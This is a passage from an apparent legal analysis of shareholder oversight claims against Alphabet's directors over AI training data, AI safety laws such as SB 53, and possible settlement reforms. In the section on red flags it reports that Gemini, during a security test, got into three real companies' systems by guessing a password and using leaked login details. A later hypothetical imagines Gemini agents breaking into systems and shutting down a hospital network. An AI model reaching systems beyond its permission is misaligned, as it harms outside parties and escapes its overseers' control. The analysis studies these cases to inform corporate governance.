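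Authors and artists first sued Google over AI training in July 2023, and more copyright holders followed in April 2024 and March 2026. In July 2026 publishers and the novelist Scott Turow brought *Hachette Book Group v. Google*, alleging among other things that Google had made unauthorized copies of works from Google Books. Google had also paid to settle earlier biometric cases. Rosen cites a $100 million settlement and an $8.75 million settlement over schoolchildren's voices and faces. He can therefore argue, as the pension funds did against Boeing's directors, that the company had broken this kind of law before and that the board should have watched for it.

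Directors who knew about these suits did not necessarily know that Google was breaking the law, since the suits were accusations that Google was contesting. In September 2025 Judge Eumi Lee dismissed the copyright claims over ten of Google's AI models and all claims against Alphabet itself, but let some infringement claims go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). The directors could say that they were waiting for the courts to settle a disputed question. That defense would be weaker if internal documents showed that managers had told them the data was pirated, but Bot Mutiny's account mentions no such documents.

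Rosen also claims that the directors violated Section 14(a). His own figures, which show Alphabet's directors and officers holding 54.3% of the votes, support the company's likely defense under *Virginia Bankshares*. A separate suit over the launch date of Alphabet's Gemini 3.5 Pro model is a proposed class action.

Besides damages, Rosen asks for governance changes, including "effective oversight of compliance with copyright and BIPA laws." Alphabet can respond that it already has a Risk and Compliance Committee responsible for both. The strength of that response depends on what the committee has done about AI training since October 2025, which should be recorded in its minutes.

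If Rosen has not asked for the minutes, his suit could hurt other shareholders, because a dismissal might block someone who had taken the time to get them before suing, as happened in the Walmart litigation.

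## Could an oversight claim over AI safety succeed against Alphabet's directors?

The 2026 suits are about where companies got their training data, not whether their models are safe. No shareholder appears to have sued Alphabet's directors because a model hurt someone, broke into a computer system or helped a criminal. It is still unclear how Delaware law would treat such a claim, as Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis pointed out in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (May 2026).

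A judge would therefore have to reason from cases about ice cream, airplanes and banks. Under those precedents, a claim over AI safety would probably fail unless the directors knowingly let Google break a safety law. Until recently, almost no laws written for advanced AI models applied to Google, but now some do.

### Who on the board watches AI?

Alphabet told shareholders in its 2026 proxy statement that the full board regularly and extensively discusses AI strategy. The Risk and Compliance Committee, created under the antitrust settlement, helps the board oversee legal, policy and other major risks, and takes up those that involve AI "as needed." The Audit Committee covers the reliability and capacity of Alphabet's infrastructure, and the compensation committee covers AI talent. Managers also assess risks across the company every year, which is meant to show directors the most serious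 ones and what the company is doing about them.

The charter that Alphabet's board adopted for its Risk and Compliance Committee on October 22, 2025 gives the committee a limited role on AI. The committee must meet at least four times a year, keep minutes and periodically review the company's main risks, but the charter does not mention AI. Managers report to the committee "as necessary or appropriate," and the committee is not responsible for risks that the full board oversees directly. Because Alphabet says that the full board oversees AI, the committee's members could reasonably conclude that AI safety is mostly not their job.

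The committee met once in 2025, when it had existed for only ten weeks. Its three members also make up the Audit Committee, which met thirteen times that year and deals mainly with accounting, auditors and finance under Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter*.

Two years earlier, one committee had a clearer role in overseeing AI. Alphabet (2024) told shareholders that regular reports from management and from what was then the Audit and Compliance Committee kept the board deeply involved in AI strategy and emerging problems. Investors still wanted AI added to that committee's charter, which already covered data privacy and civil and human rights, according to a shareholder proposal in Trillium's *Alphabet, Inc* (2024). The board did not add AI, and in October 2025 it removed civil and human rights from the charter.

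SHARE (2026), a Canadian group that represents investors, repeated the request with two asset managers, Parnassus Investments and PFA Pension. It pointed out that Microsoft, Meta, Cisco and others had already made a board committee responsible for AI. Alphabet's board replied that its committees' broad charters let them stay "nimble and flexible." The proposal won less than 4% of the vote in June 2026. Excluding shares held by the founders and other insiders, support was probably about 10%.

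### Could a court find no system at all?

A plaintiff would have to show that Alphabet's directors utterly failed to set up any way of hearing about AI risk. A court almost certainly could not find this from what Alphabet has made public. The board discusses AI and receives a yearly risk assessment, and one of its committees must keep minutes. By contrast, the boards in the Blue Bell case and the first Boeing case allegedly had no safety committee and did not regularly discuss safety.

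The plaintiff's best argument would be that discussing AI strategy doesn't amount to overseeing AI safety. Directors can spend hours on data centers, market share and launch dates without seeing the result of a safety test. Alphabet's proxy statement says that the board regularly covers AI strategy, but is less specific about how often directors hear about dangerous capabilities, accidents or failed tests. If two years of minutes showed many discussions of strategy and none of those safety issues, the claim would look more like the one against Blue Bell.

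The charter's phrase "as necessary or appropriate" would help the plaintiffs a little because it lets managers decide when to report, and similar freedom counted against the directors in the Teligent case. The board also told shareholders that AI is "fundamental to our core operations," which would make it hard to deny that AI is mission critical.

Alphabet could point to the safeguards described in its proxy statement: more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which staff tried to make its models misbehave, tests by outside firms such as Apollo Research, and internal committees on AI risk that include board members. But most of this is the work of managers, and Blue Bell's directors could not defend themselves by citing their managers' dealings with food inspectors. The committees that include directors are better evidence, though Alphabet does not say which directors sit on them or how often they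 meet.

An oversight claim fails if the directors made a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the risk, even a poor one. A plaintiff should request and read the board minutes before bringing the claim.

### Which warnings could count as red flags?

A plaintiff would have better prospects if she could show that the directors had received a warning and ignored it. In their account of Zurn's Boeing decision, Yim and colleagues list four conditions that a warning must meet:

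- The directors actually saw it.
- It showed a need to act so clear that ignoring it implies conscious disregard of duty.
- It pointed to misconduct similar to what later caused the harm.
- It concerned more than a routine business risk.

The company must also have lost something, or there is nothing to recover. The table applies these points to the main candidates at Alphabet.

| Warning | Did the directors know? | Did it signal illegality? | Did Alphabet lose money? |
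|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini entered three companies' systems in a test in May 2026 | No public evidence that they knew before September 2026; almost certainly since | Weakly, as nobody seems to have intended it | No sign of it |
| Suits over chatbots and minors, now settled | Probably | Plaintiffs alleged it, but no final ruling | Probably, but the terms are not public |
| Suit over Google Assistant recordings, now settled | Probably | Plaintiffs alleged it | $68 million |
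| Suits over false statements by Google's AI | Yes, by April 2026 | Plaintiffs alleged it, and a Brazilian court ordered damages | Some |
| Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in 2025 | Probably | Yes | The cost of a recall |

Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for safety. The exercise targeted a fictional company, and Gemini was not supposed to have internet access, but it did. The fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Gemini guessed a password to get into the real company's service, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. In the other two cases, it used login details it found in public online repositories. Google said that Gemini stopped each time once it realized it had reached a real company, according to Eastern Eye's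 *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

Irregular notified the affected AI companies of its testing problem in late July. Google did not make the incident public until the Wall Street Journal reported it in September. By then, Google was one of the few leading AI developers that had not disclosed such a lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google said it had no need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

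This resembles the Google+ bug of 2018. Both times Google learned of a fault, saw no sign of harm, said nothing in public and then had to respond to a story in the Journal. But this time Google says it notified the authorities and made sure that the three companies knew. And no one has produced a memo like the one in 2018 that warned of regulators' interest.

The incident alone would not support an oversight claim. American computer-crime law mainly punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission, and neither Google nor Irregular seems to have intended the incident. Google says nobody was harmed, and Alphabet has reported no loss.

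It could matter a great deal in a later case, however. After September 2026, Alphabet's directors could hardly claim not to know that Gemini can break into real companies' systems. If a Gemini model did the same thing for a paying customer and caused damage, a plaintiff could point to a warning about very similar conduct. She would want the board's minutes from autumn 2026, which should show what the directors asked managers to do.

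**Chatbots and minors.** Google licensed technology from Character.AI and hired its founders in 2024. Families later sued both companies, alleging that Character.AI's chatbots had harmed children, including a 14-year-old boy who killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of his mother's case go ahead. Alphabet and Character.AI have since settled such suits, according to SHARE.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also ordered Alphabet and six other companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. An order from a regulator is more likely to reach the board than an ordinary lawsuit, but the FTC was asking for information and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Alphabet's directors could also say that Character.AI was a separate company whose product they did not control, though they could not use that defense if Gemini harmed a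 child in the same way.

**False statements.** Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian investor, put forward a proposal at the 2026 annual meeting that listed suits against Google in Delaware, Washington, Minnesota and Brazil over falsehoods produced by its AI, though one of them, by the publisher of *Rolling Stone*, was mainly over Google's use of its articles. The directors knew of such complaints, because they printed the proposal in the proxy statement and recommended a vote against it. Their reply described tests, filters and training methods that reduce errors. Alphabet conceded that its models still get things wrong, but this is the sort of response that protected Boeing's directors.

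The warning that most resembles those in the Boeing cases concerns Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. In October 2025 the federal road safety regulator began investigating Waymo over a car that had driven around a stopped school bus. Schools in Austin, Texas, reported more cases, and Waymo recalled its software that December. Passing a school bus that has stopped to let children on or off is already illegal, so the violation doesn't depend on a new AI statute. The recall shows that the company responded, which would make bad faith hard to prove. The directors would be in a much worse position if they learned that the fix had failed and stopped paying attention.

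### When a safety failure also breaks the law

Until 2025, a plaintiff suing over the safety of an advanced AI model would usually have faced the same problem as the SolarWinds plaintiffs, who could not point to a law that required better security. Four sets of rules now reduce that problem.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train the most powerful AI models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company like Google must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. It must also publish a safety report when it releases a new model covered by the law, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

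The duty to follow the framework could make the biggest difference to a Caremark claim. When Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, published a voluntary safety framework in 2024, Google could ignore it without breaking any law. Under SB 53, a board that knowingly allows Google to break its published framework is allowing it to break the law. But Google writes the framework, so it can reduce its legal exposure by promising less, and it can change the framework later as long as it publishes the change and gives reasons.

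The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, covering mostly death, injury and catastrophic harm, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Google probably did not have to report the Gemini intrusions under this law because they hurt nobody.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement starting in 2028. An audit could help a plaintiff more than a general duty to be careful, because a written finding that Google is breaking the law would be hard for the board to dismiss as vague.

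The European Union's AI Act carries the largest penalties. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. Alphabet's 2025 revenue was about $400 billion, so the maximum fine would be about $12 billion. Caremark suits have mostly concerned American law, but directors who knowingly let a company break European law would have trouble defending that as a business decision.

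The European duties are less precise than the Californian ones, which can make bad faith harder to prove. Directors know whether Google has published a report, but they may honestly disagree with a regulator about whether the company has reduced a risk enough.

California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. Whether a general assistant like Gemini counts as a companion chatbot may depend on how Google designs it and how people use it.

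The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is different because it is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding." Pichai signed it on September 29, 2026, with Trump and executives of Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It commits the companies to internal controls, independent audits and board scrutiny, according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). An independent committee of each board is supposed to receive the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes what they find, according to Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk to sign White House Super Intelligence*.

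Alphabet could break every part of the accord without violating positive law, so a breach would not establish bad faith. The accord could still produce evidence, because if an outside auditor reported a failed safeguard to Alphabet's board committee, the directors would have a specific written warning. If the report also showed that Google was violating its California framework, it would warn them of illegality. False public claims about the audits could also create liability, because the FTC can pursue companies for deceiving consumers.

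### An accident after reports to the board

Suppose that in every quarter of 2027, managers tell the Risk and Compliance Committee that Gemini agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, sometimes enter systems they have no permission to use. Each report gives the number of cases, their causes and a new safeguard, but the number does not fall. In 2028, an agent working for a medical supplier gets into a hospital's network and shuts it down. Patients die, and Alphabet pays $3 billion to settle the resulting claims.

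A shareholder would have two advantages over the plaintiffs in the second Boeing case. The reports warned of the same failure that caused the deaths, whereas Boeing's plaintiffs could not connect most of the warnings to the missing bolts. Alphabet's loss is also large and easy to measure.

A shareholder's oversight claim over AI safety would probably fail. Alphabet's directors could compare the reports they received to the ones on false stamps at Boeing, which Vice Chancellor Zurn did not treat as red flags because managers kept working on the problem. Zurn also wrote that directors who believe they are reasonably doing their job do not face oversight liability.

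Evidence that the directors knowingly tolerated the problem would strengthen the case. Suppose engineers had proposed switching off the agents' internet access until they found a solution, and the board refused because customers would leave. That would look more like the Regions Bank case, in which the directors allegedly let an illegal practice continue until they could replace its revenue. Alphabet would answer that the intrusions were accidents, not an illegal practice. That answer would become less convincing the longer the company kept selling a product it knew was breaking into other people's systems.

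The deaths might influence a judge, although the size of a disaster is weak evidence of what directors intended. Yim and colleagues list the small number of injuries in the 2024 Boeing accident among the facts that set it apart from cases that survived. They also advise boards to act especially quickly on violations that have lasted a long time or could kill people.

### A known breach of a safety statute

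Suppose instead that Google says in its published framework that it will not release a model that fails a certain cybersecurity test until it has added stronger safeguards. Managers tell the board in a slide that a new model has failed, that the safeguards will take three months and that a competitor is about to release a similar model. The directors approve an immediate release.

This is the strongest case of the three. Google has broken SB 53 by not following its own framework, and the directors knowingly agreed to this for commercial reasons. The plaintiff would not need to argue that they ignored a red flag, because she could rely on the Massey Energy case, in which directors allegedly chose to break safety laws for profit. She could probably also get the slide, since the board received it in connection with an action it took.

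The weak point of an oversight claim is the amount of money at stake. If nothing goes wrong, Alphabet's loss may be a $1 million fine and some legal fees, and few law firms would take a case worth so little. If criminals use the model to shut down a payment network and Alphabet has to pay for the damage, the same decision could support a claim for billions, but the plaintiff would have to show that the missing safeguards would have prevented the attack. European fines could also increase Alphabet's loss without an accident.

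A board with competent lawyers would rarely leave such a record. Its lawyers would probably tell Google to amend its framework before the release and publish the change with its reasons, which California allows. The directors would then be approving a risky but legal release.

If managers had hidden the failed test, the directors would have a good defense because they did not know about it. The executives who hid it might not, because a plaintiff can bring oversight claims against officers too, as in the McDonald's case.

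### A rushed release that breaks no law

Suppose, finally, that Google cuts its testing of a new model from eight weeks to one in order to match a competitor. It publishes the required reports, follows its framework and tells the board that some researchers object. The model then gives dangerously wrong medical advice to thousands of people. Alphabet withdraws it, pays damages and loses a tenth of its market value.

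A Caremark claim would almost certainly fail. The board weighed speed against quality and got it wrong, and the Citigroup and SolarWinds rulings protect that kind of business decision. Boeing's plaintiffs made a similar argument about the pressure to build planes faster. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that they lost partly because they did not allege that the production targets themselves broke the law. The firm reads the decision as reassurance for companies that set ambitious targets after an informed assessment of the risks.

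In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before it published a safety report, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul. No statute then in force in the United States required the report. The same delay today would pose the same danger to the public, but a board that knowingly approved it would be approving a violation, because SB 53 requires a company to publish a report by the time it releases a new model of this kind.

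The plaintiff's only realistic argument would rest on the broader wording about "corporate trauma" that Zurn quoted, and no plaintiff appears to have won on that alone. The researchers' objections would have to be extraordinary to support such a claim, for example if nearly everyone involved had told the directors to expect deaths and the board had never discussed the warning.

### Should judges look harder at AI?

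The case for stricter review starts with *Marchand*'s idea that directors must monitor mission-critical risks themselves. AI is plausibly such a risk at Alphabet. The law on AI is new and full of gaps, so directors may be the only people outside management who can stop a dangerous release. If courts enforce only statutes, boards have the least reason to guard against dangers that lawmakers have not yet recognized.

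Opponents of oversight claims over AI safety doubt that judges can tell a reckless release from a reasonable one. AI researchers themselves disagree about which dangers are real and which tests measure them, and after an accident almost any earlier warning seems to have been right. Directors who fear liability might also ask for fewer candid reports, because each one could later become evidence in a lawsuit. Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, considers the *Caremark* doctrine a mistake and has argued against extending it to environmental and social risks. His argument applies easily to AI risks that don't involve breaking the law.

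The two positions conflict less than they seem to on whether the board must have a system. A judge can see that directors never asked for the results of a cybersecurity test without understanding the test itself. *Marchand* already allows that inquiry, and judges could apply it to AI safety without deciding how safe a model should be.

The cases conflict more over how closely a court should review a board's response to what it learns. In the second Boeing case the court largely deferred to the directors, and in the Regions Bank case it examined the directors' reasons for delay. For AI, the Regions Bank approach seems workable where managers have told the board that Google is breaking a specific rule, because the judge can compare the conduct with the rule. Without such a rule, the judge would have to decide how much risk is too much. Legislators and regulators are better placed to decide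 that, though they have been slow to do so.

According to Debevoise, after the Boeing decision, a second safety problem does not make bad faith easier to prove, even at a company that has promised to reform. Alphabet has settled three derivative suits, but a plaintiff in an AI case could not rely on that history unless the earlier problems resembled the new one.

### Harm to people who own no shares

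A derivative suit recovers the company's loss, which may have little to do with the harm the company has done. Suppose the waste oil that the ferry captains dumped in the harbor ruins a mussel farm. If the farmer never proves where the oil came from, the ferry company loses nothing and Nora has no damages to recover. If the farmer wins $2 million from the company, Nora can try to make the directors repay it. Any repayment would go to the ferry company, and the farmer's recovery depends on his own lawsuit.

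The same would be true of the three companies whose systems Gemini entered. Google says they suffered no harm. If they had, they would have to sue Google themselves, and Alphabet's shareholders would have a claim against the directors only if Alphabet then had to pay. A *Caremark* claim over harm to outsiders therefore depends on other law, such as victims' right to sue or regulators' power to fine, to turn that harm into a loss for the company.

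The gap between the harm an AI accident causes and the loss shareholders bear is widest for the worst accidents, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that an AI developer had risked an uninsurable disaster. His proposal would make the company pay outsiders more, and so increase the loss that shareholders could try to recover from directors.

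Many of Alphabet's shareholders have interests that its stock price does not reflect. A diversified pension fund would lose far more from an AI disaster that damaged the whole economy than from a fall in Alphabet's shares. John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon made this argument about large banks in 2014 and proposed broader liability for bank directors and officers, among other reforms. Under Delaware law, a fund that brought a derivative suit on Alphabet's behalf could not recover its losses on other companies, because the court would count only Alphabet's losses.

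## If an AI suit were settled, what board reforms could it bring, and would they bind?

An oversight claim over AI safety would probably fail in court, but Alphabet might settle one anyway. It settled in 2020 and 2025 before any judge had ruled on whether the complaints were strong enough to go forward. Storyfa's *Google settles shareholder lawsuit, will spend $500M on being less evil* (2025) quotes a Google spokesperson on the 2025 settlement, "To avoid protracted litigation we're happy to make these commitments."

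### Why a weak claim can settle

Most of the cost of a derivative suit comes after a motion to dismiss fails. The plaintiffs can then demand emails and question directors under oath, and the company usually pays for the directors' lawyers as well as its own. In an AI case, the plaintiffs would want emails from the engineers who chose the training data or ran the safety tests. Authors suing Google over copyright would want those emails too, and some could become public.

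Suppose Alphabet's lawyers put the chance of dismissal at 80%. A motion to dismiss costs $3 million, and if it fails, discovery and a trial cost another $40 million. Fighting the suit would then cost $11 million on average ($3 million plus a fifth of $40 million), not counting bad publicity or the risk of losing. Settling for less would make financial sense, even though the company would probably win.

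Insurance makes settling even cheaper for the directors, who pay nothing to promise a new committee. In the 2025 agreement, which Scott+Scott filed, Alphabet promised to have the defendants' insurers pay the plaintiffs' lawyers, apart from an initial share that works like a deductible. Directors' policies typically exclude deliberate wrongdoing only after a court has made a final finding of it, so insurers will usually pay for a settlement but may refuse to pay a judgment for bad faith.

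The plaintiffs' lawyers also have a reason to settle, since they earn nothing if the judge dismisses the case. Fortune (2016), reporting on an earlier derivative suit against Alphabet's board, cited critics who consider such suits little more than a shakedown, with companies using shareholders' money to pay lawyers to go away. That criticism fits Alphabet's spending promises better than its Risk and Compliance Committee. Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, told Judge Lin that the committee had been a bigger fight than the money, according to the transcript from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

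If the chance of dismissal rises to 95%, the average cost of fighting falls to $5 million. Alphabet would then have little reason to pause the case and negotiate, as it did in 2020 and 2025. It could file a motion to dismiss and wait, and the plaintiffs might drop the suit or accept measures the company had already planned. The first rulings in the AI suits against other companies' leaders will affect this estimate. Law professor Ann Lipton thinks these early suits may be "feelers" to see how courts respond while the law on AI training remains unsettled, the ABA Journal reported.

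Losses for Google in the copyright cases would strengthen the shareholders' bargaining position. The antitrust suit was on hold for three years while Google lost three related cases, which improved the shareholders' position without a ruling on their complaint. Directors who expect such losses may also prefer a settlement to a dismissal. If a judge dismisses a suit because the shareholder should have made a demand on the board first, Alphabet still owns the claim and a future board could pursue it, whereas a release in a settlement ends the claim.

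### Six terms a plaintiff could ask for

The next agreement will probably be modeled on the earlier ones. The 2025 agreement forbids amendments without every party's consent, "except as otherwise provided in Paragraph 1.6." But its paragraph 1.6 contains the $500 million promise, which is unrelated to amendments. In the 2020 *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement*, paragraph 1.6 let the board modify the terms. The drafters seem to have copied the old clause and forgotten to update the paragraph number.

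A plaintiff could therefore start from clauses that Alphabet has already accepted.

| Draft term on AI | Closest clause Alphabet has accepted | Who would notice a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| The Risk and Compliance Committee's charter makes it responsible for AI safety, including dangers that break no law | Paragraph 1.4 of the 2025 agreement, which created the committee and gave it compliance | Anyone, because the charter is public |
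| Google's head of AI safety meets the committee alone every quarter | Paragraph 1.2(c)(3) of the 2020 agreement, which gave the heads of compliance and investigations a formal line to the audit committee. No precedent for private meetings | Staff and directors |
| Google reports serious AI incidents to the committee within 72 hours, and the committee votes on a response | The same paragraph, which required quarterly updates on the gravest misconduct cases. No precedent for a deadline or a vote | Staff and directors, and perhaps a shareholder who inspects the minutes |
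| An outside firm audits Google's compliance with its published safety framework every year | The 2014 pharmacy settlement, which required an audit or outside review of advertising compliance every two years | Directors and the auditor |
| Alphabet publishes a yearly count of incidents, the auditor's main findings and its response | Paragraphs 1.3(c) and 1.4(c) of the 2020 agreement, which required a public update and a "high-level summary" of spending | Anyone if the report is missing, only insiders if it is incomplete |
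| The terms last five years, and only a court can change them | At least five years in 2014 and 2020, and four in 2025. Only the 2014 settlement required a court order for changes | Anyone who follows the court's docket |

**Adding AI oversight to a board committee's charter** is the easiest term to win, because directors can amend the charter without a shareholder vote, though Alphabet's board has refused investors who asked for this change. The charter makes an exception for risks that the full board oversees directly, and the settlement would also have to remove that exception for AI. Otherwise, the board could take AI oversight back from the committee without breaking the settlement's terms.

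Having the safety chief report directly to a board committee helps only if she is willing to speak up, and she may hesitate to criticize the people who decide her pay. A stronger term would require the committee's consent before Google could dismiss her or cut her pay, but Alphabet has never agreed to anything similar. California's SB 53 already requires large AI developers to let certain safety employees raise concerns anonymously and to share those concerns with the developer's officers and directors every quarter. A settlement would add a named person whom the directors could question.

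A settlement would need a fixed list of incidents that must be reported, because the 2020 agreement left Google's staff to judge which were serious enough. The list could include a model entering an outside system without permission, failing a test in the published framework, or deceiving its testers. It would have covered Gemini's intrusions in May 2026.

The committee's vote matters because it would make a report much harder to withhold from shareholders. Under the 2025 limits on inspecting records, Alphabet could argue that shareholders are not entitled to see a report the committee heard but did not vote on.

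**The outside audit** overlaps with the White House accord that Sundar Pichai signed in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, but a court could enforce the same audit for a few years if it were written into a settlement. The 2025 agreement is a poor model for the audit because it has Google's own staff test compliance controls. The plaintiff should also ask for the committee, not management, to choose the firm and receive its full report.

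**The published report** would have to include numbers. Under the 2020 wording, Alphabet could satisfy its duty with a few sentences about its progress.

A fixed term for reforms is harder to set for AI than for harassment policy. Google released several generations of Gemini between 2024 and 2026, so a test chosen in 2027 could be useless by 2030. A duty to report and vote would stay useful longer than a list of technical limits.

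### Who could take Alphabet to court?

In Scott+Scott's *Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers called the $500 million "enforceable" funding. A federal court kept the power to enforce the agreement, but only the people and funds that signed it clearly have the right to ask it to do so. Everyone covered by the release can enforce the release, but employees, customers and other shareholders get no right to enforce the reforms.

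The two pension funds that signed would struggle to spot a breach because their lawyers had to return or destroy Alphabet's documents within 60 days of the settlement's effective date, as the 2020 settlement also required. The only progress report with a deadline also goes to Alphabet's own board committee. The agreement sets no penalty for breaking a promise, and the directors keep their release even if Alphabet breaks one.

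Every term in the table except the public ones would have the same weaknesses. The cheapest fix would be a yearly sworn statement, filed with the court, in which a senior executive confirms that Alphabet has kept each promise and lists any exceptions. None of the three settlements required one. It would cost Alphabet little, and an executive who signed a false statement would risk punishment by the court.

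Another shareholder could also file a new derivative suit, arguing that directors who knowingly let Alphabet break a court-approved agreement acted in bad faith. That theory seems plausible but untested in Delaware, and the shareholder would still need to show that the breach cost Alphabet money.

### Could the founders empty the terms?

Larry Page and Sergey Brin could not cancel a settlement by shareholder vote, because it is a contract with the company. But they elect the directors, and the directors can change some of the terms. Paragraph 1.9 of the 2025 agreement lets the board modify promises on the same conditions as the 2020 settlement, including 30 days' notice to the plaintiffs' lawyers.

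Paragraph 1.9 lets the board alter the reforms in paragraphs 1.1 to 1.4, which include the Risk and Compliance Committee, but not the management councils, the $500 million spending promise or the rules on preserving chats. Lin saw "real value" in the committee, but said the value of the spending promise depended on how much Alphabet had already been spending. An AI settlement should not let the board change the committee's duties without a court order, a requirement Google accepted for its reforms in 2014.

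A settlement term can become ineffective even if nobody changes it, because the board chooses the committee's members. If a member pressed too hard on AI, the board could move her to another committee, or the founders could decline to reelect her the following June. The 2016 suit that Fortune covered sought three independent board candidates. Alphabet did not promise any in 2020 or 2025, and a candidate whom both founders opposed would lose anyway.

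### The power to delay a model

All six draft terms concern process, affecting what directors hear, who tells them and what they write down. Google could follow every one of them and still release a dangerous model. The board already has the authority to stop any release, but a settlement could add a rule requiring it to decide whether to do so.

The closest precedent is the 2020 rule against severance for employees who left while under investigation, because the board had to review any exception before Google paid. An AI version might read: "Google will not release a model that has failed a test in its safety framework. If management believes extraordinary circumstances justify a release, the board must review them first."

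Google could escape this rule by rewriting the framework, so the clause should refer to the framework as it stood on the day the parties signed. Alphabet accepted similar wording in the 2025 agreement, which refers to the Justice Department's guidance on compliance programs as it was at the time of the settlement. But the tests in that version of the framework would gradually become outdated, so a court would need to approve replacements.

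Alphabet would resist this term far more than the others. Withholding severance saves the company money, while delaying a flagship model for three months could mean losing billions of dollars and a lead over competitors. Feldman told Lin that the plaintiffs' first demand letter in the antitrust case, which he thought ran to 21 single-spaced pages, asked for much more than Alphabet finally accepted. If a committee with no power over products was the hardest part of that negotiation, a plaintiff with a weak AI claim has little hope of winning a rule about releases, though a plaintiff whose complaint had survived a motion to dismiss might win one.

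An outside monitor with a veto is even less likely. Delaware law puts the board in charge of running the company, so directors would have good grounds to refuse to hand such a decision to an outsider. The 2020 rule leaves the final decision to the directors, and an AI settlement would do the same.

### What a release would give up

In return for these terms, the directors would want a release at least as broad as the one in 2025. That release covers claims based on anything "alleged or referred to in any of the complaints," including claims unknown when the parties signed. It binds Alphabet and every shareholder who might sue on its behalf. It also protects Alphabet's employees, so the company gave up claims against managers whom the plaintiffs never sued.

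If Phil Rosen settled his suit over AI training in 2027 under the 2025 wording, and a memo surfaced a year later in which managers told the board that a dataset was pirated, no shareholder could use the memo to sue the directors over their earlier decisions about that dataset.

A plaintiff who wants safety reforms would naturally justify them by describing safety failures in her complaint, including Gemini's intrusions. But even a passing reference to an event brings it within the release, so with each example she adds, Alphabet's shareholders may lose another claim. She could agree to a narrower release that names the events it covers. In 2020 and 2025 the parties listed particular lawsuits that the release did not cover, so exceptions are negotiable.

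The release stops at the settlement's effective date, but an AI model can stay in use for years after the decisions that made it unlawful or unsafe. If Google trained a model on pirated books in 2025 and still sells it in 2028, a shareholder would argue the sales are new conduct. The directors would argue the harm came from the training, which the release covers. The parties should resolve this in the settlement's text.

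Whatever its terms, a settlement would leave authors, people whose voices Google recorded, and regulators able to pursue the company, because a derivative release gives up only claims that belong to Alphabet. Warnings from before the settlement could probably also serve as evidence in a suit over later conduct, since the release bars old claims but not evidence of what directors knew.

The first shareholder to settle can also end a stronger suit brought by another. In 2025 the pension funds promised to help the defendants get related suits dismissed, and a separate suit in California state court had to end before the settlement could take effect. If several shareholders sue over AI, Alphabet could negotiate with whichever one asks for the least, a tactic lawyers call a reverse auction. Other shareholders can object before the judge approves the deal, but they would not have seen the company's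 documents.

### Do the reforms protect directors or expose them?

Boeing's directors won dismissal in 2026 largely because of oversight structures created by an earlier settlement. Debevoise notes that the plaintiffs did not even argue that Boeing lacked a reporting system, because the 2021 settlement had produced such extensive ones. For example, the settlement had made safety a standing item at every board meeting. An AI committee would protect Alphabet's directors in the same way. After a serious accident, a shareholder would struggle to claim that the directors had no way of hearing about AI risk, and would have to prove that they consciously ignored a warning.

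That is difficult when the minutes show activity. Debevoise advises companies to record each risk along with the diagnosis of the problem, the person responsible for it and the response. Directors who follow this advice gain a strong defense even if their response turns out to be too weak, as Boeing's did. The wording of the 2025 agreement would also help them, because it lets directors cite the settlement to support a defense based on the release but bars anyone from using it as evidence that they did anything wrong.

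The opposing argument is that regular reports remove a director's best excuse, which is not having known. There is no public evidence that Alphabet's board knew about Gemini's intrusions before September 2026. Under a 72-hour rule, the Risk and Compliance Committee would have learned of them soon after Google did, in a dated document that a shareholder could probably inspect. If the committee had done nothing and a similar intrusion had later caused a large loss, its members could not have used that excuse.

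SB 53 makes this argument stronger than it was at Boeing. An auditor's written finding that Google is violating its own safety framework would warn the board of a breach of law, and directors who then voted to carry on would leave proof that they knew. Most boards would fix the problem to avoid creating that record, in which case the reform would have worked without a lawsuit.

The wording of the reporting clause mostly determines which effect is stronger. The 2025 agreement requires "periodic updates on principal risks," and a board could satisfy that with general slides that identify no broken rule and require no decision. Those slides would help directors show that they were paying attention but would contain little that could count as a red flag. Neglect would be much easier to prove if the clause required managers to name the rule at stake, propose a remedy with a deadline, and report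 again if they missed the deadline.
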